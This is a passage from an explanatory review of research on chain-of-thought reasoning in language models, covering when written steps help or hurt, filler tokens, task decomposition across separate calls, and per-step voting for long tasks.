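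The benefit also depended on the task in other recent tests. *Task Complexity Matters* (2026) compared the two modes on sentiment analysis. Thinking helped in 12 of 14 comparisons when a model had to choose among fine-grained emotion labels, but it lowered the score in 36% to 57% of comparisons on simpler sentiment tasks. Written steps can evidently help with a difficult judgement that involves no mathematics.

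Extended thinking is less useful for working out what a person has left unsaid. *Implicit Intelligence* (2026) tests whether AI agents infer a user's unstated needs. With extended thinking, the scores of GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 rose by about 1.5 points each, but Claude Sonnet 4.5's fell by half a point and GPT-5's fell noticeably.

### When worked examples get in the way

Chain-of-thought prompting originally gave the model worked examples to imitate. Pushkin, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve*, tested whether such examples still help, using GSM8K and three small models from 2024. Mathstral was trained for mathematics, Qwen2.5 is a general model with strong reasoning scores, and Llama 3.1 is a general model without an emphasis on reasoning. For prompts with examples, the table shows the best score across different numbers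 of examples and answer formats.

| Prompt | Mathstral 7B | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| The problem alone | 83.8 | 88.6 | 67.3 |
| The problem and "Let's think step by step" | 86.1 | 90.9 | 81.4 |
| Human-written worked examples | 74.2 | 87.6 | 80.3 |
| The model's own worked examples, written step by step | 85.5 | 91.6 | 84.4 |

Mathstral and Qwen2.5 did worse with human-written examples than with the problem alone, and all three models did worse with these examples than with the simple step-by-step instruction. Pushkin and colleagues suggest that the examples distract a capable model by making it copy an unfamiliar style and format. The models' own examples, which were in a familiar style, did little or no harm, which supports this explanation.

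Qwen2.5's best score with human-written examples is 87.6, only one point below its score when given the problem alone. The paper's text gives the best score as 83.4, which would make the gap five points, but its full results include the higher score. The evidence against worked examples is much stronger for Mathstral.

The way researchers extract answers can also make examples look more useful than they are. Qwen2.5 appeared to score 3.0% with one example in the prompt and 81.1% with 16. The first score was so low because 96.5% of the responses didn't give the final answer in the format the software required. When the researchers instead had the model restate its final answer as a number, the same solutions scored 86.9% with one example and 84.5% with 16, so the model had learned the format from the extra examples but hadn't improved at mathematics.

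Mathstral writes out a full solution even when given only the problem, so looser guidance did not mean fewer steps here. Llama, by contrast, sometimes answers first and reasons afterwards. In one problem about mixing fruit drinks, it began with the wrong answer of 16 litres, correctly calculated 15, and then went back to 16. Answering first could explain why a simple instruction to think step by step raised Llama's score by 14 points. The study compared models of roughly the same age on one easy benchmark, so its claim about what happens as models improve is partly a prediction.

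### Many different problems or a few long ones

*Boule or Baguette?* (Tong, Çakar and Pehlevan, 2026) tests written steps in a setting where they ought to work well. It introduces a dataset of more than 23 million statements in propositional logic, which combines simple claims using words such as "and", "or" and "implies". Each statement comes with a proof or disproof that a computer can check.

The researchers fine-tuned two versions of each model, one to write the proof before answering and the other to answer immediately. They trained both on statements with proofs up to the median length, then tested them on statements with longer proofs.

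The results depended on the breadth and depth of each set of statements. Breadth is the number of different statements of a given size, and depth is the number of steps needed to settle one. Models that wrote proofs usually did better on the two broad, shallow sets, especially when the models were large, while models that answered immediately did better on the two narrow, deep sets.

The biggest gap was on statements about the pigeonhole principle (if there are more pigeons than holes, at least one hole must contain at least two pigeons). Proofs of these statements can be extremely long. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model scored up to 50 points higher when it answered immediately.

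One major reason was that proof-writing models often failed to finish. They generated text until they reached a verdict, and on deep problems many never reached one. They gave fewer wrong verdicts overall, but this doesn't show that their finished proofs were more reliable, because an unfinished proof contains no verdict.

*Boule or Baguette?*, the Kempner Institute's November 2026 summary for general readers, gives another reason: long traces dilute the information needed for the right answer. This explanation comes from a simpler experiment in which a tiny model had to decide whether one symbol in a chain led to another. More chains hurt the model that answered immediately but not the one that wrote out the links. Longer chains had the opposite effect. Doubling the model's width let it learn chains about twice as long when it answered immediately, but only about 1.4 times as long when it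 wrote out the links. Tong and colleagues caution that this does not fully explain the results for larger models.

The models in these experiments learned to copy fixed proofs, including any dead ends in the search. Modern reasoning models develop their own traces through reinforcement learning and may be better at stopping or changing course. The study is therefore evidence that long written solutions can fail, but weaker evidence that current reasoning models should skip them.

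### Tasks that written steps make harder

People sometimes do worse at a task when they have to put their thinking into words. In *Mind Your Step (by Step)*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2024) tested language models on scaled-up versions of six such tasks from psychology. Chain of thought clearly lowered performance on three of them.

In one task, models saw 15 strings of letters generated by hidden rules and had to decide whether a new string followed the same rules. Guessing would score 50%. GPT-4o scored 87.5% when it answered directly and 64.4% with chain of thought, and Claude 3 Opus fell from 70.7% to 62.7%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score did not change significantly. The reasoning model o1-preview scored 57.7% on a subset where GPT-4o scored 94.0% without steps, but the two models may differ in other ways, so reasoning may not account for the whole gap. Liu and colleagues propose that models,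 like people, can pick up some statistical patterns better than they can describe them.

The second task was to recognise a face among five candidates who all matched the same description, including hair colour, eye colour and age group. All six models tested scored lower with chain of thought, and GPT-4o's score fell from 64.0% to 51.2%. The proposed explanation for this task is that words are too coarse to capture the differences between the faces.

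The third task shows most clearly how written steps can go wrong. A model had to learn which of two groups each of ten vehicles belonged to, with feedback after every guess. One feature predicted the group 80% of the time, while the licence plate identified each vehicle exactly. GPT-4o needed an average of 2.9 passes through the list when it answered directly and 12.5 with chain of thought. Its accuracy with chain of thought stalled at about eight out of ten, the score it would get by relying on the 80% feature, because the steps followed the wrong strategy. Chain of thought did as well as direct answers when a strongly worded prompt told the model to match licence plates.

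Writing out steps did not consistently make the other three tasks harder. One task was to decide whether two statements contradicted each other, and on one set of these problems, GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 53.2% to 93.9% with steps. Psychology can help identify where steps might cause problems, but models won't necessarily do worse with steps on the tasks that people do worse when they think aloud.

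No one seems to have published a rerun of the three harmful tasks on newer models, but related tests suggest that the problem persists. In *SyntaxBench* (2026), which tests operations on individual characters, thinking lowered Qwen3.6-27B's accuracy from 89.9% to 81.9% when the prompt contained one example, but made almost no difference to Gemma 4 31B. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) found that longer reasoning was associated with more failures on tests of understanding other people's beliefs and intentions. Harder questions could explain that pattern, since they tend to prompt longer reasoning. But limiting thinking tokens reduced the failures, which suggests that the extra reasoning caused some of them.

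## Do the steps help through their content or their length?

On problems that need several dependent calculations, written steps help mainly through their content. When researchers replace the steps with meaningless text of similar length, most or all of the gain usually disappears. Some recent models can use meaningless text to do calculations they don't write out, but on competition mathematics this produces only a small part of the gain from written steps.

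Wang and Reid (2026), in *Does Verbose Chain-of-Thought Really Help?*, illustrate their method with a short word problem. Someone has 6 toys, buys 8 more, gives away 5 and doubles what remains. A model might write 6 + 8 = 14, 14 − 5 = 9 and 9 × 2 = 18. These steps could help by storing intermediate results, such as the 14, for the model to use later. They also give the model more computation before it answers, and if that is all that matters, a row of dots might help just as much. On other questions, steps might help the model recall relevant knowledge, such as a formula it would not otherwise use.

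### How writing extends a calculation

A transformer, the type of network behind these models, passes each token through a fixed number of layers. Each layer can combine information from the current token and earlier ones, but it works only on the output of the layer below. The number of layers therefore limits how many operations the network can perform in sequence before it produces a token.

A hypothetical two-layer model can do one arithmetic step in each layer. On the toys problem, the first layer finds 14 and the second finds 9, leaving no layer for the doubling before the model answers. If the model writes "14" first, that number becomes part of the input, and the next pass can use both layers for the remaining steps. Writing dots would not help this model, because a later position can use an earlier position's result only in a higher layer. A value found in the top layer therefore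 can't be used until the model writes it down.

Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, proved a general version of this:

$$\mathsf{SIZE}[T(n)] \subseteq \mathsf{CoT}[T(n), \log n, 1]$$

The left side is the set of problems that a circuit of about $T(n)$ logic gates can solve for an input of length $n$. The right side is the set that a transformer with a fixed number of layers can solve by writing about $T(n)$ tokens. The other two terms describe the size and precision of the transformer's internal numbers. In the proof, each written token records the output of one gate, and the model looks up earlier outputs to compute the next. Without written tokens, such a transformer can solve only problems that break down into a few rounds of parallel work. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and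 Sabharwal, 2023) finds that a chain whose length grows only logarithmically with the input adds little power, while one that grows in proportion to it adds more.

Li and colleagues also trained small transformers to combine a long series of rearrangements of five objects. Models that wrote each intermediate arrangement learned the task well, while those that didn't mostly scored about 20%, the same as guessing, even when their training included the intermediate arrangements as extra targets. The advantage therefore came from being able to read the results back, not just from richer training data.

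The theorem shows that suitable network weights exist, but not that training will find them. It allows a different network for each input length. The claim that some problems require written steps assumes a standard conjecture in complexity theory. The theorem describes what happens as problems grow while the number of layers stays fixed, but the toys problem needs only three operations, and a model with dozens of layers may well solve it without writing any steps. The theorem also gives no reason to expect longer wording of the same steps to help, since every token in the proof carries a new result.

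### Dots, equations and late explanations

Wei and colleagues tested the rival explanations in 2022 by changing the worked examples in their prompts. The table shows the percentage of problems that LaMDA 137B, an early Google model, solved in each of four sets of word problems.

| What the model writes | GSM8K | SVAMP | ASDiv | MAWPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 6.5 | 29.5 | 40.1 | 43.2 |
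| Dots, then answer | 6.4 | 28.0 | 39.4 | 41.3 |
| Equation, then answer | 5.4 | 35.1 | 45.9 | 50.1 |
| Answer, then steps | 6.1 | 30.7 | 38.6 | 43.6 |
| Steps, then answer | 14.3 | 36.7 | 46.6 | 57.9 |

The dots did not help on any of the four datasets. An equation alone produced most of the gain on SVAMP and ASDiv, where problems tend to need few steps, but none on the harder GSM8K. Wei and colleagues think the model needed ordinary language to work out what the GSM8K problems meant. In one GSM8K problem, Mike scores 4 points in his first 20 minutes of ping pong and 25% more in the next 20. The model wrote 4 + 20 × 0.25 = 6. This equation misreads the problem but happens to equal the correct total, 9, so the model also got the arithmetic wrong.

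Putting the steps after the answer was meant to test whether steps help by bringing up relevant knowledge. The result shows that seeing examples of reasoning does not by itself help the model recall what it needs. But a model that has already answered cannot use knowledge its steps bring up, so steps may still help in this way when they come first.

### When meaningless tokens do help

Filler tokens, such as dots or a sequence of numbers, can help when a problem splits into independent parts. Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024), in *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, trained a four-layer transformer to decide whether any three items in a list add up to zero, ignoring carried tens. On lists of 12 items, it scored 100% with dots and 66% without, even though the version without dots trained for five times as many steps. Each dot can handle one pair of items without needing a result from another dot, and a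 later layer can check for a third item that completes the sum.

The model had difficulty learning to do this. It succeeded when half of its training examples contained written sums that divided the problem into the same independent pairs. When trained on dots alone, it did no better than a model without them, and training on dots mixed with steps that built on one another failed in eight of nine runs. This difficulty may help explain why Claude 2 and GPT-3.5 gained nothing from filler in earlier tests.

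Many newer models do gain, without any special training. Greenblatt (2025), in *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, made models answer mathematics problems immediately, after either a count from 1 to 100 or several copies of the problem. These are the results on arithmetic expressions with five to seven operations, as percentages:

| Model | Problem once | With filler | Problem ten times |
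|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 46.8 | 58.7 | 59.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 43.2 | 56.8 | 60.3 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 53.2 | 31.8 | 68.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 25.0 | 26.2 | 33.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 16.7 | 18.0 | 17.2 |
| GPT-4o | 15.0 | 14.2 | 14.3 |

On 907 fairly easy competition problems, counting to 300 raised Claude Opus 4.5's score from 45.2% to 51.0%. Dots and dummy Latin text worked about as well as numbers. The same model solved 90.6% with up to 12,000 tokens of written reasoning, so the gain from filler was about an eighth of the gain from reasoning. Counting to 3,000 gave only 50.2%, so more filler would not have closed the gap.

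The benefit of filler also depends on the task. DeepSeek-V3 did not improve reliably in Greenblatt's arithmetic test, but it did in four tests in *Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, 2026). The table shows accuracy without and with filler.

| Task | DeepSeek-V3 | Kimi K2 |
|---|---|---|
| Add a given number to one recalled fact | 54 → 72 | – |
| Add two recalled facts | 21 → 24 | 27 → 36 |
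| Find a letter in a recalled name | 61 → 70 | 69 → 75 |
| Solve a chain of equations | 31 → 61 | 18 → 36 |

Brauer and colleagues then examined the networks' internal values at the filler positions. When a model had to add two facts, such as the atomic numbers of tungsten and carbon, the first number tended to appear at early filler positions and the second at later ones. The sum appeared in the last layers, just before the answer. The model's answers also depended on these values. On the equations, copying the filler's internal values from one problem into another changed the answer about 35% of the time and produced the other problem's answer in 6% of cases.

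Calculation over filler still looked different from written reasoning. On the equations, the intermediate results appeared in progressively deeper layers, in the same order as when DeepSeek-V3 answered without filler. With written steps, each result appeared just before the model wrote it. *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT* (2024) reports the same timing in other arithmetic problems. This fits the theory, because filler gives a model more positions to work in but no additional layers. It can therefore help with a short chain of equations but not with one of unlimited length.

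### A second look at the question

Repeating a prompt also adds tokens, so its benefit could come from length. *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs* tests this by padding the prompt with full stops to the length of the repeated version, which did not improve accuracy. Repetition helped most when a model had to find something in a list. For example, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite's accuracy at giving the 25th name in a list of 50 rose from 21% to 97%.

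For these models, most of them released in 2024, the benefit therefore came from repeating the content. GPT-5.2 showed the same pattern in Greenblatt's test, where repetition helped and filler did not. For Claude Opus 4.5, repetition and filler worked about equally well, so the added length may explain most of its gain.

Repetition doesn't always help. *Asking Again and Again* (Shaier, 2024) repeated only the question in three sets of reading and factual questions and found no effect. Repeating the whole prompt also adds little when models reason step by step, perhaps because they often restate parts of the question already. Written steps may therefore help partly by restating the question.

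### The same solution in fewer or more words

Wang and Reid compared long and short solutions that models had written naturally. They sampled many solutions to each question from 25 models, then paired a shorter solution with one at least 1.5 times as long that followed the same plan. A language model judged, with the numbers hidden, whether the plans matched, and Claude Opus 4.8 repeated the judgements as a check. The table shows how many percentage points more accurate the longer solutions were on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, with uncertainty intervals in brackets.

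| Type of model | Main judge | Claude Opus 4.8 as judge |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill | +1.9 (1.0 to 2.7) | +3.2 (2.2 to 4.3) |
| Other reasoning models | −0.5 (−1.0 to 0.0) | −0.7 (−1.2 to −0.1) |
| Models without reasoning training | +0.4 (−1.6 to 2.3) | −2.4 (−4.6 to −0.2) |

For most reasoning models, extra length made almost no difference. Longer solutions had looked worse before the pairing only because models write more on problems that are hard for them. On GSM8K, extra length did help some weaker models, including Mistral 7B, which gained 7.9 points.

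In a separate analysis of the extra text, restating or elaborating a step was no more common when the longer solution won than when it lost. Checking was more common in wins, most clearly for the DeepSeek-R1-Distill models. So a longer solution could follow the same plan and still contain something new, and the new content seems to be what helped. The shorter solutions were complete chains of thought, so this experiment can't show how well the models would do with much less text.

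Wang and Reid also tested the effect of length by adding irrelevant text. Qwen3-32B turned correct GSM8K solutions into outlines of different lengths that stopped before the last calculation, and six models had to supply the answer. The first column of results shows the effect of padding a 19-word outline to about 119 words with fluent but irrelevant text. The second shows how much better the models did with a real outline of about 139 words than with the padded one.

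| Model | Effect of padding | Advantage of real steps over padding |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | +4.9 | +24.7 |
| Phi-3-mini | +1.1 | +11.7 |
| Yi-1.5-9B | −2.1 | +5.6 |
| Qwen3-4B | +1.0 | +5.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | −2.5 | +7.1 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | −1.1 | +2.1 |

This is strong evidence that length alone does not explain the benefit of detailed steps. It doesn't contradict the gains from filler in other studies, because these six models are relatively small and the outline already contained most of the calculation.

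In a third experiment, the researchers rewrote models' own solutions in concise and wordy versions, hid the numbers and asked four models for the answer. They used two methods to check that the versions were equivalent. Across eight benchmarks, the wordy version did better in 25 of 32 comparisons by at least one method, and in 20 if only the language model judge is used. Most gains were between one and four points, but OLMo-2-7B gained 27.6 points when joining the last letters of words, and Qwen3-30B lost 20.6 when tracking coin flips.

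Under stricter masking, the wordy version's advantage on arithmetic was typically about three times as large. Hiding the numbers reduces the concise toys solution to a few arithmetic signs, while the wordy version still describes buying toys and giving them away, so the result shows that words are useful when the numbers are missing. Wang and Reid see it as a sign that good prose helps a model reason, but when they kept the numbers and cut models' own 300-word solutions to about 27 words, accuracy did not measurably fall.

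### Wrong, missing and redundant steps

If the content of the steps matters, errors in them should lower accuracy. Wang and Reid replaced one correct step with an incorrect one, which lowered GSM8K accuracy by 5 to 20 points. On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no common-sense questions, models scored 9 to 34 points lower with a faulty chain of steps than with none.

In *Fragile Thoughts*, Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026) gave 13 models partial solutions to GSM8K problems and had the models finish them. They altered the partial solutions in five ways, testing each on 100 problems. The table shows the effect of each change on accuracy, in percentage points.

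| Change to the partial solution | Average | Ministral 3B | GPT-4o mini | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong calculation | −18.0 | −58 | −25 | −7 |
| Different units | −8.6 | −33 | −20 | −8 |
| False claim credited to the problem's author | −2.8 | −7 | +2 | 0 |
| Missing steps | −2.2 | −15 | 0 | 0 |
| Redundant remarks | −0.4 | −6 | −4 | 0 |

In one problem, the altered solution gave 42 + 14 as 54. GPT-4o mini halved the wrong sum and answered 27 instead of 28. Larger models often recalculated, and Gemini 3 Flash's response described a similar error as a typo. This shows that larger models can redo easy arithmetic, but recalculating is less likely to correct an error in a long or difficult calculation.

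The small effect of missing steps doesn't mean that the steps were unnecessary, because some models wrote them out again before answering. The redundant remarks are also a weak test of length, because most models already scored close to 100% and the padded solution in the published example states the final answer. In damaged-step experiments more broadly, a model may copy a stated answer instead of following the steps. *The Last Word Often Wins* (Garcia, 2026) examines this problem. One control removes the closing answer, and another leaves the steps correct but makes the closing answer wrong.

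### How much a single step matters

Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, measured the importance of steps without altering them. At each point in a solution, they had the model continue 50 times and counted how often it reached the same final answer as the original. The importance of step $a$ after the text $s$ is

$$A(s,a) = Q(s,a) - V(s),$$

where $V$ is the chance of reaching that answer before the step and $Q$ is the chance after it. One solution to a geometry problem contained two similar-looking remarks about a possible mistake. The first had no effect. The second uncovered a sign error and raised the chance from about 52% to 94%.

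In the small Qwen3 models tested, few steps changed the chance of a right answer by more than ten percentage points, though harder problems were more likely to have at least one such step. With thinking on, Qwen3-1.7B was on course for the right answer from the first step in 61% of responses, compared with 24% with thinking off. Du and colleagues conclude that thinking mostly helps by making the right answer likely before the reasoning starts.

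The model may still need the reasoning, because each continuation includes all the steps it has yet to write. A model that reliably works through the toys problem would score close to 100% at the start, even if it could never get to 18 without writing 14 and 9. A low importance score therefore means the model would probably have reached the same answer by another route or with different wording.

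### Which explanation fits which task

For long chains of dependent calculations, the evidence suggests that the steps help mainly by storing intermediate results. The extra computation also matters, but it is useful because the model can read its earlier results. This also fits Sprague and colleagues' finding that most of the gain on word problems came from writing out the calculation, and little from planning it.

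Length alone can help with short calculations or problems with many independent parts, if the model has learned to use it. Claude 3 Opus was the earliest model in which Greenblatt found a measurable gain from filler or from repeating the problem, and many newer models gain too.

The knowledge explanation has the least direct support. When the models in Brauer and colleagues' test failed to add two facts, the network usually contained both facts and lacked only the sum. Steps may still help when a model has knowledge but fails to use it, as with the slang phrase that Gemini 1.5 Pro could explain but mistranslated. On most factual and common-sense questions, though, written steps add little accuracy, so there is little gain to explain.

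## What is gained and lost when stages run as separate calls?

Splitting a problem across separate calls usually lowers accuracy if the model could have handled it in one, because the later calls lack information that the first one had. Splitting can raise accuracy when a single prompt would otherwise contain several hard questions, or when a task has so many steps that rare errors add up.

### Two early designs

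Least-to-most prompting passes a lot of information from one call to the next. In *Least-to-Most Prompting Enables Complex Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Zhou, Schärli and colleagues (2022) had a model list easier sub-problems and then solve them in order. Each call receives the earlier sub-problems with their answers, and the last sub-problem is the original question. One task was to join the last letters of the words in a list. For "think, machine, learning", one call works out that "think, machine" gives "ke". The next call receives that result and only has to add the "g".

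The table compares the method with chain of thought on code-davinci-002, a GPT-3 model. In the SCAN test, a model turns commands such as "run left and walk" into sequences of actions.

| Task | Chain of thought | Least-to-most |
|---|---|---|
| Last letters, 4 words | 84.2 | 94.0 |
| Last letters, 12 words | 31.8 | 74.0 |
| SCAN, long sequences | 16.2 | 99.7 |
| GSM8K, all problems | 60.9 | 62.4 |
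| GSM8K, problems with at least five steps | 39.1 | 45.2 |

The method helped most when the test problems were longer than the worked examples in the prompt. Giving chain of thought eight examples instead of two raised its score on 12-word lists only to 38.4. On GSM8K, the method slightly lowered accuracy on two-step problems. The GSM8K prompt put the sub-questions and their answers in a single call, so the small overall gain there is not evidence about the effect of separate calls.

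Zhou and colleagues found that the model could solve almost every GSM8K problem it had failed once they gave it a handwritten decomposition, so the difficult part was finding the right sub-problems. Letter lists and SCAN commands are easy to split, which helps explain the large gains on them.

*Decomposed Prompting* (Khot, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) passes on much less information. One prompt, the decomposer, keeps the original question and writes sub-questions one at a time. Software sends each sub-question to a handler, either a separate prompt with its own worked examples or an ordinary tool such as a search engine. To join the first letters of "Jack Ryan", one handler splits the name into words, another finds the first letter of each word, and a third joins them, all without receiving the original question.

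On a similar task with letters at other positions, this design beat both chain of thought and least-to-most prompting, even when those prompts spelled out the same procedure. GPT-3 had trouble finding a letter by its position, and a dedicated handler could give it more examples of that step. The handlers also didn't need to see the rest of the question, since the first letter of "Ryan" is the same whatever else is asked, but many sub-questions are less self-contained.

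### The cost of hiding the original question

In *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning*, Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) tested the effect of having a model answer each sub-question in isolation. They gave an early Claude model 1,200 multiple-choice questions from four datasets, covering facts, elementary science and common misconceptions. The model either wrote an ordinary chain of thought, wrote and answered sub-questions in one call, or answered each sub-question in a separate call before a final call combined the results.

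They also tested whether the written steps were faithful, meaning the steps reflected how the model reached its answer. In one test, they added mistakes to the steps and counted how often the answer changed. In another, they put misleading hints in the prompt, such as a wrong answer suggested by the user.

| | Chain of thought | Sub-questions in one call | Sub-questions in separate calls |
|---|---|---|---|
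| Accuracy | 86.0 | 85.6 | 81.8 |
| Answers that changed after an added mistake | 9.6 | 28.7 | 33.6 |
| Effect of misleading hints on accuracy | −11.3 | −16.0 | −3.6 |

Writing sub-questions reduced accuracy very little when everything stayed in one call. Moving them to separate calls lowered accuracy on all four datasets, by 3.8 points on average, but accuracy was still 2.1 points higher than when answering directly with worked examples.

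In return, misleading hints did much less damage, because the calls that answered sub-questions didn't receive them. Withholding information can help when some of it is misleading, and it makes the written steps a better guide to how the model reached its answer. For someone who needs to check a model's reasoning, that may justify losing a few points of accuracy.

The 3.8-point loss has two possible causes, however, because the separate-call version changed both the number of calls and what each call could read.

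### The decomposition tax, step by step

Bu and colleagues removed this ambiguity by making the same calls in their strict and full pipelines. Later stages receive the original problem only in the full pipeline, and the decomposition tax is the accuracy lost when they don't receive it. Their main pipeline has four stages. The first lists the quantities and the question in a mathematics problem. The second writes the expressions to compute, the third solves them, and the fourth gives the answer in a fixed format.

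A hand-off between stages can lose information that the next stage needs. In the GSM8K problem where Courtney's count of 48 people is 20% too high, the first stage might pass on only "48 people, 20%, actual number of people?". The second stage would then have both numbers but no indication that 48 is the inflated one.

The researchers ran 21 open-weight models on 200 problems from MATH-500 and 200 from GSM-Hard. The table shows MATH-500 accuracy for gemma-3-12B, which had the largest tax in the main tests, and for the three newest models in the study. The last column shows accuracy for a single call with a chain of thought.

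| Model | Strict pipeline | Full pipeline | One ordinary call |
|---|---|---|---|
| gemma-3-12B | 15.0 | 55.5 | 79.5 |
| gemma-4-12B | 45.0 | 82.0 | 86.5 |
| gpt-oss-20B | 55.5 | 78.0 | 81.5 |
| Granite-4.1-8B | 55.5 | 65.5 | 71.0 |

Gemma-3-12B scored 64.5 points lower with the strict pipeline than with one call. Giving the later stages the original problem recovered 40.5 of those points, or 63%. That was also the median share recovered across all comparisons where the strict pipeline was clearly worse than one call. The four-stage design itself accounted for the other 24 points.

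The newest models still did worse with separate calls, but the full pipeline brought all three within six points of a single call. For gemma-4-12B, almost all of the loss came from missing information. A single call still did best for every model in the table and for most models in the study. The full version of the four-stage pipeline beat a single call in only 17 of 104 comparisons. A few models hit the 4,096-token limit in their single calls, so the true gap may be larger.

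The full version's extra length did not by itself help on GSM-Hard. The placebo with the problem's words blanked out changed three models' accuracy by −1.0, −0.5 and −1.0 points. In a related test, showing half the words recovered almost none of what the complete problem did, and showing three quarters recovered 15% to 40%. The researchers didn't run the placebo on MATH-500, where the tax was largest.

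### What to write at a hand-off

Much of the tax depended on the instructions for a single stage. In a three-stage pipeline, Bu and colleagues varied whether the first stage had to keep "every relationship stated between" the quantities, and whether it wrote a list or prose. These are the taxes for gemma-3-12B on MATH-500, in points:

| What the stage passes on | As prose | As a list |
|---|---|---|
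| Quantities, question and relationships | 4.5 | 7.0 |
| Quantities and question only | 11.5 | 36.5 |

Asking for the relationships adds only a few words to the prompt, and it lowered the tax on lists for all nine models tested on MATH-500 and for three of four on GSM-Hard. But part of the effect seems to come from the word "numerical" and similar terms. Removing the mathematical vocabulary from the three-stage prompts lowered the tax on the bare list by 11.5 to 35 points for the seven models that had one.

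If only one stage can be given the problem again, it should usually be the one after the hand-off that loses information. One experiment tested this with a pipeline that lost information between its second and third stages. Showing the problem to the third stage raised gemma-3-12B's accuracy on MATH-500 by 23.5 points, compared with 25 points for showing it to every later stage. Showing it only to the second stage lowered accuracy by 2.5 points. For all seven models, showing it to the third stage worked better than showing it to the second on both benchmarks, and showing it to the second lowered accuracy on MATH-500. It makes sense that showing it to the second stage didn't help, because the third stage still received an incomplete summary, but it's unclear why it did harm.

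The researchers could not find a simple rule for which stages most need to see the problem. They predicted that leaving it out would hurt a stage whose prompt allowed only an expression as output, but not a stage that was allowed to reason. In a new pipeline, however, the stage that could reason lost more performance for all four models. Designers therefore have to test each of their own stages separately.

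These results cover a narrow range of conditions. The models had between 1 and 24 billion parameters, both benchmarks were mathematical, and the researchers wrote the pipelines by hand. On a letter-joining task, the tax was smaller than on MATH-500 in all four comparisons, but these covered only two models. The strict pipeline also keeps less earlier output than least-to-most prompting, since it drops everything except the last output. The researchers did not test the strict pipeline with the extra tokens that the full one used, which it could have spent on a second attempt or longer reasoning.

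### Putting several tasks in one prompt

The evidence so far favours keeping one problem in one call, but that doesn't mean several problems should share a call. In *On the Fragility of Tasks under Composition*, Li, Brockmoeller and colleagues (2026) selected questions that a model had answered correctly in all three attempts when each was asked alone. They put 3, 6, 10 or 20 of these unrelated questions in one prompt and scored each answer.

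Accuracy fell on six of the eight datasets when models had to answer several questions at once. The exceptions were simple factual questions and StrategyQA, which need little reasoning. Claude Opus 5 lost about 7 points on GPQA-Diamond when given ten questions at once, although it had answered each of them correctly three times. Smaller models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 lost the most. Running out of context was rarely the cause, since most responses used less than a quarter of it.

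The explanation seems to be that models think less about each question when there are more of them. The researchers labelled the questions so that they could count the thinking tokens for each one. In the open-weight models, the counts approximately followed a power law:

$$\frac{T(k)}{T(1)} \approx k^{m}$$

Here $T(k)$ is the number of thinking tokens a question gets when $k$ questions share the prompt. The median exponent across models and datasets was $m = -0.54$. At that exponent, each of ten questions gets $10^{-0.54} \approx 29\%$ of the thinking tokens it would get alone. A question that normally gets 5,000 tokens would get about 1,440, and ten such questions would use about 14,400 in total instead of 50,000. The exponent ranged from −0.04 to −0.88, so the share for ten questions could be from 91% to 13%.

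Reasoning shrinks by about the same proportion on easy and hard questions, but accuracy falls most on questions that need long reasoning. A model often writes more than an easy question needs and can safely cut most of it, while questions that need long reasoning leave less to cut. Cutting the reasoning short from outside also hurt accuracy on the same kinds of questions, which supports this explanation.

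The strongest model in the study lost less accuracy than the 7-point figure might suggest. Li and colleagues also tested models on GPQA-Diamond without first selecting the questions each model could reliably solve. Batching six questions together lowered Claude Opus 5's accuracy by only 0.9 points, from 89.5 to 88.7. It also reduced tokens per question by just 18%, compared with the cut of about 62% predicted by the median exponent. On the same test, the 7-billion-parameter R1 model lost 25.5 points.

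Running every question separately uses more tokens than necessary, because the model reasons for too long on the easy ones. The researchers measured which questions each model tended to get wrong in a batch, then grouped the robust questions together and put the fragile ones in small batches. This kept accuracy about the same as with separate calls and used 43% fewer tokens on average. But they had to test the same questions in batches first. When a simple predictor sorted new questions instead, token use fell by an average of only 9% on GPQA-Diamond and 4% on MATH-500. One model's list of fragile questions is also a poor guide to another's, because different models mostly failed on different questions.

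The questions in this study were independent, so nothing was lost by separating them. The stages of one problem usually depend on each other, so we can't tell from this study whether to run them as separate calls.

### How errors accumulate, and what voting changes

Long tasks provide a different reason to split. Suppose a task has 100 steps, a single mistake ruins the result, and the model gets each step right 99% of the time, independently of the others. The chance of getting through all 100 is

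$$0.99^{100} \approx 0.37.$$

If each step is 99% accurate and errors are independent, the chance of completing 1,000 steps without an error is about 1 in 23,000. Running each step as a separate call doesn't change this calculation unless it makes the steps more accurate, but it does make it possible to catch an error before the next step builds on it.

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, did this by voting on every step. The software keeps sampling answers to the same step until one answer is $k$ votes ahead of every other. If each sample is right with probability $p$, and all the wrong samples agree with each other (the worst case), the right answer wins with probability

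$$\frac{p^k}{p^k + (1-p)^k}.$$

The table applies this formula to a model that is right 99% of the time. The last column is the number of moves in the puzzle they later solved.

| Required lead | Chance of 100 correct steps | Chance of 1,048,575 correct steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no vote) | 37% | practically 0 |
| 2 | 99.0% | practically 0 |
| 3 | 99.99% | 34% |
| 4 | almost 100% | 99% |

A lead of four takes about four calls per step on average, because the samples nearly always agree. The required lead grows with the logarithm of the number of steps, so the total number of calls grows only slightly faster than the number of steps.

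A majority vote over whole answers would not work here because, with 1,000 steps, almost no attempt would be completely correct. Voting on single steps works because correct answers are common at each step.

The formula assumes that the right answer is more likely than any wrong one at every step, and that errors are independent across samples.

### Towers of Hanoi in one call

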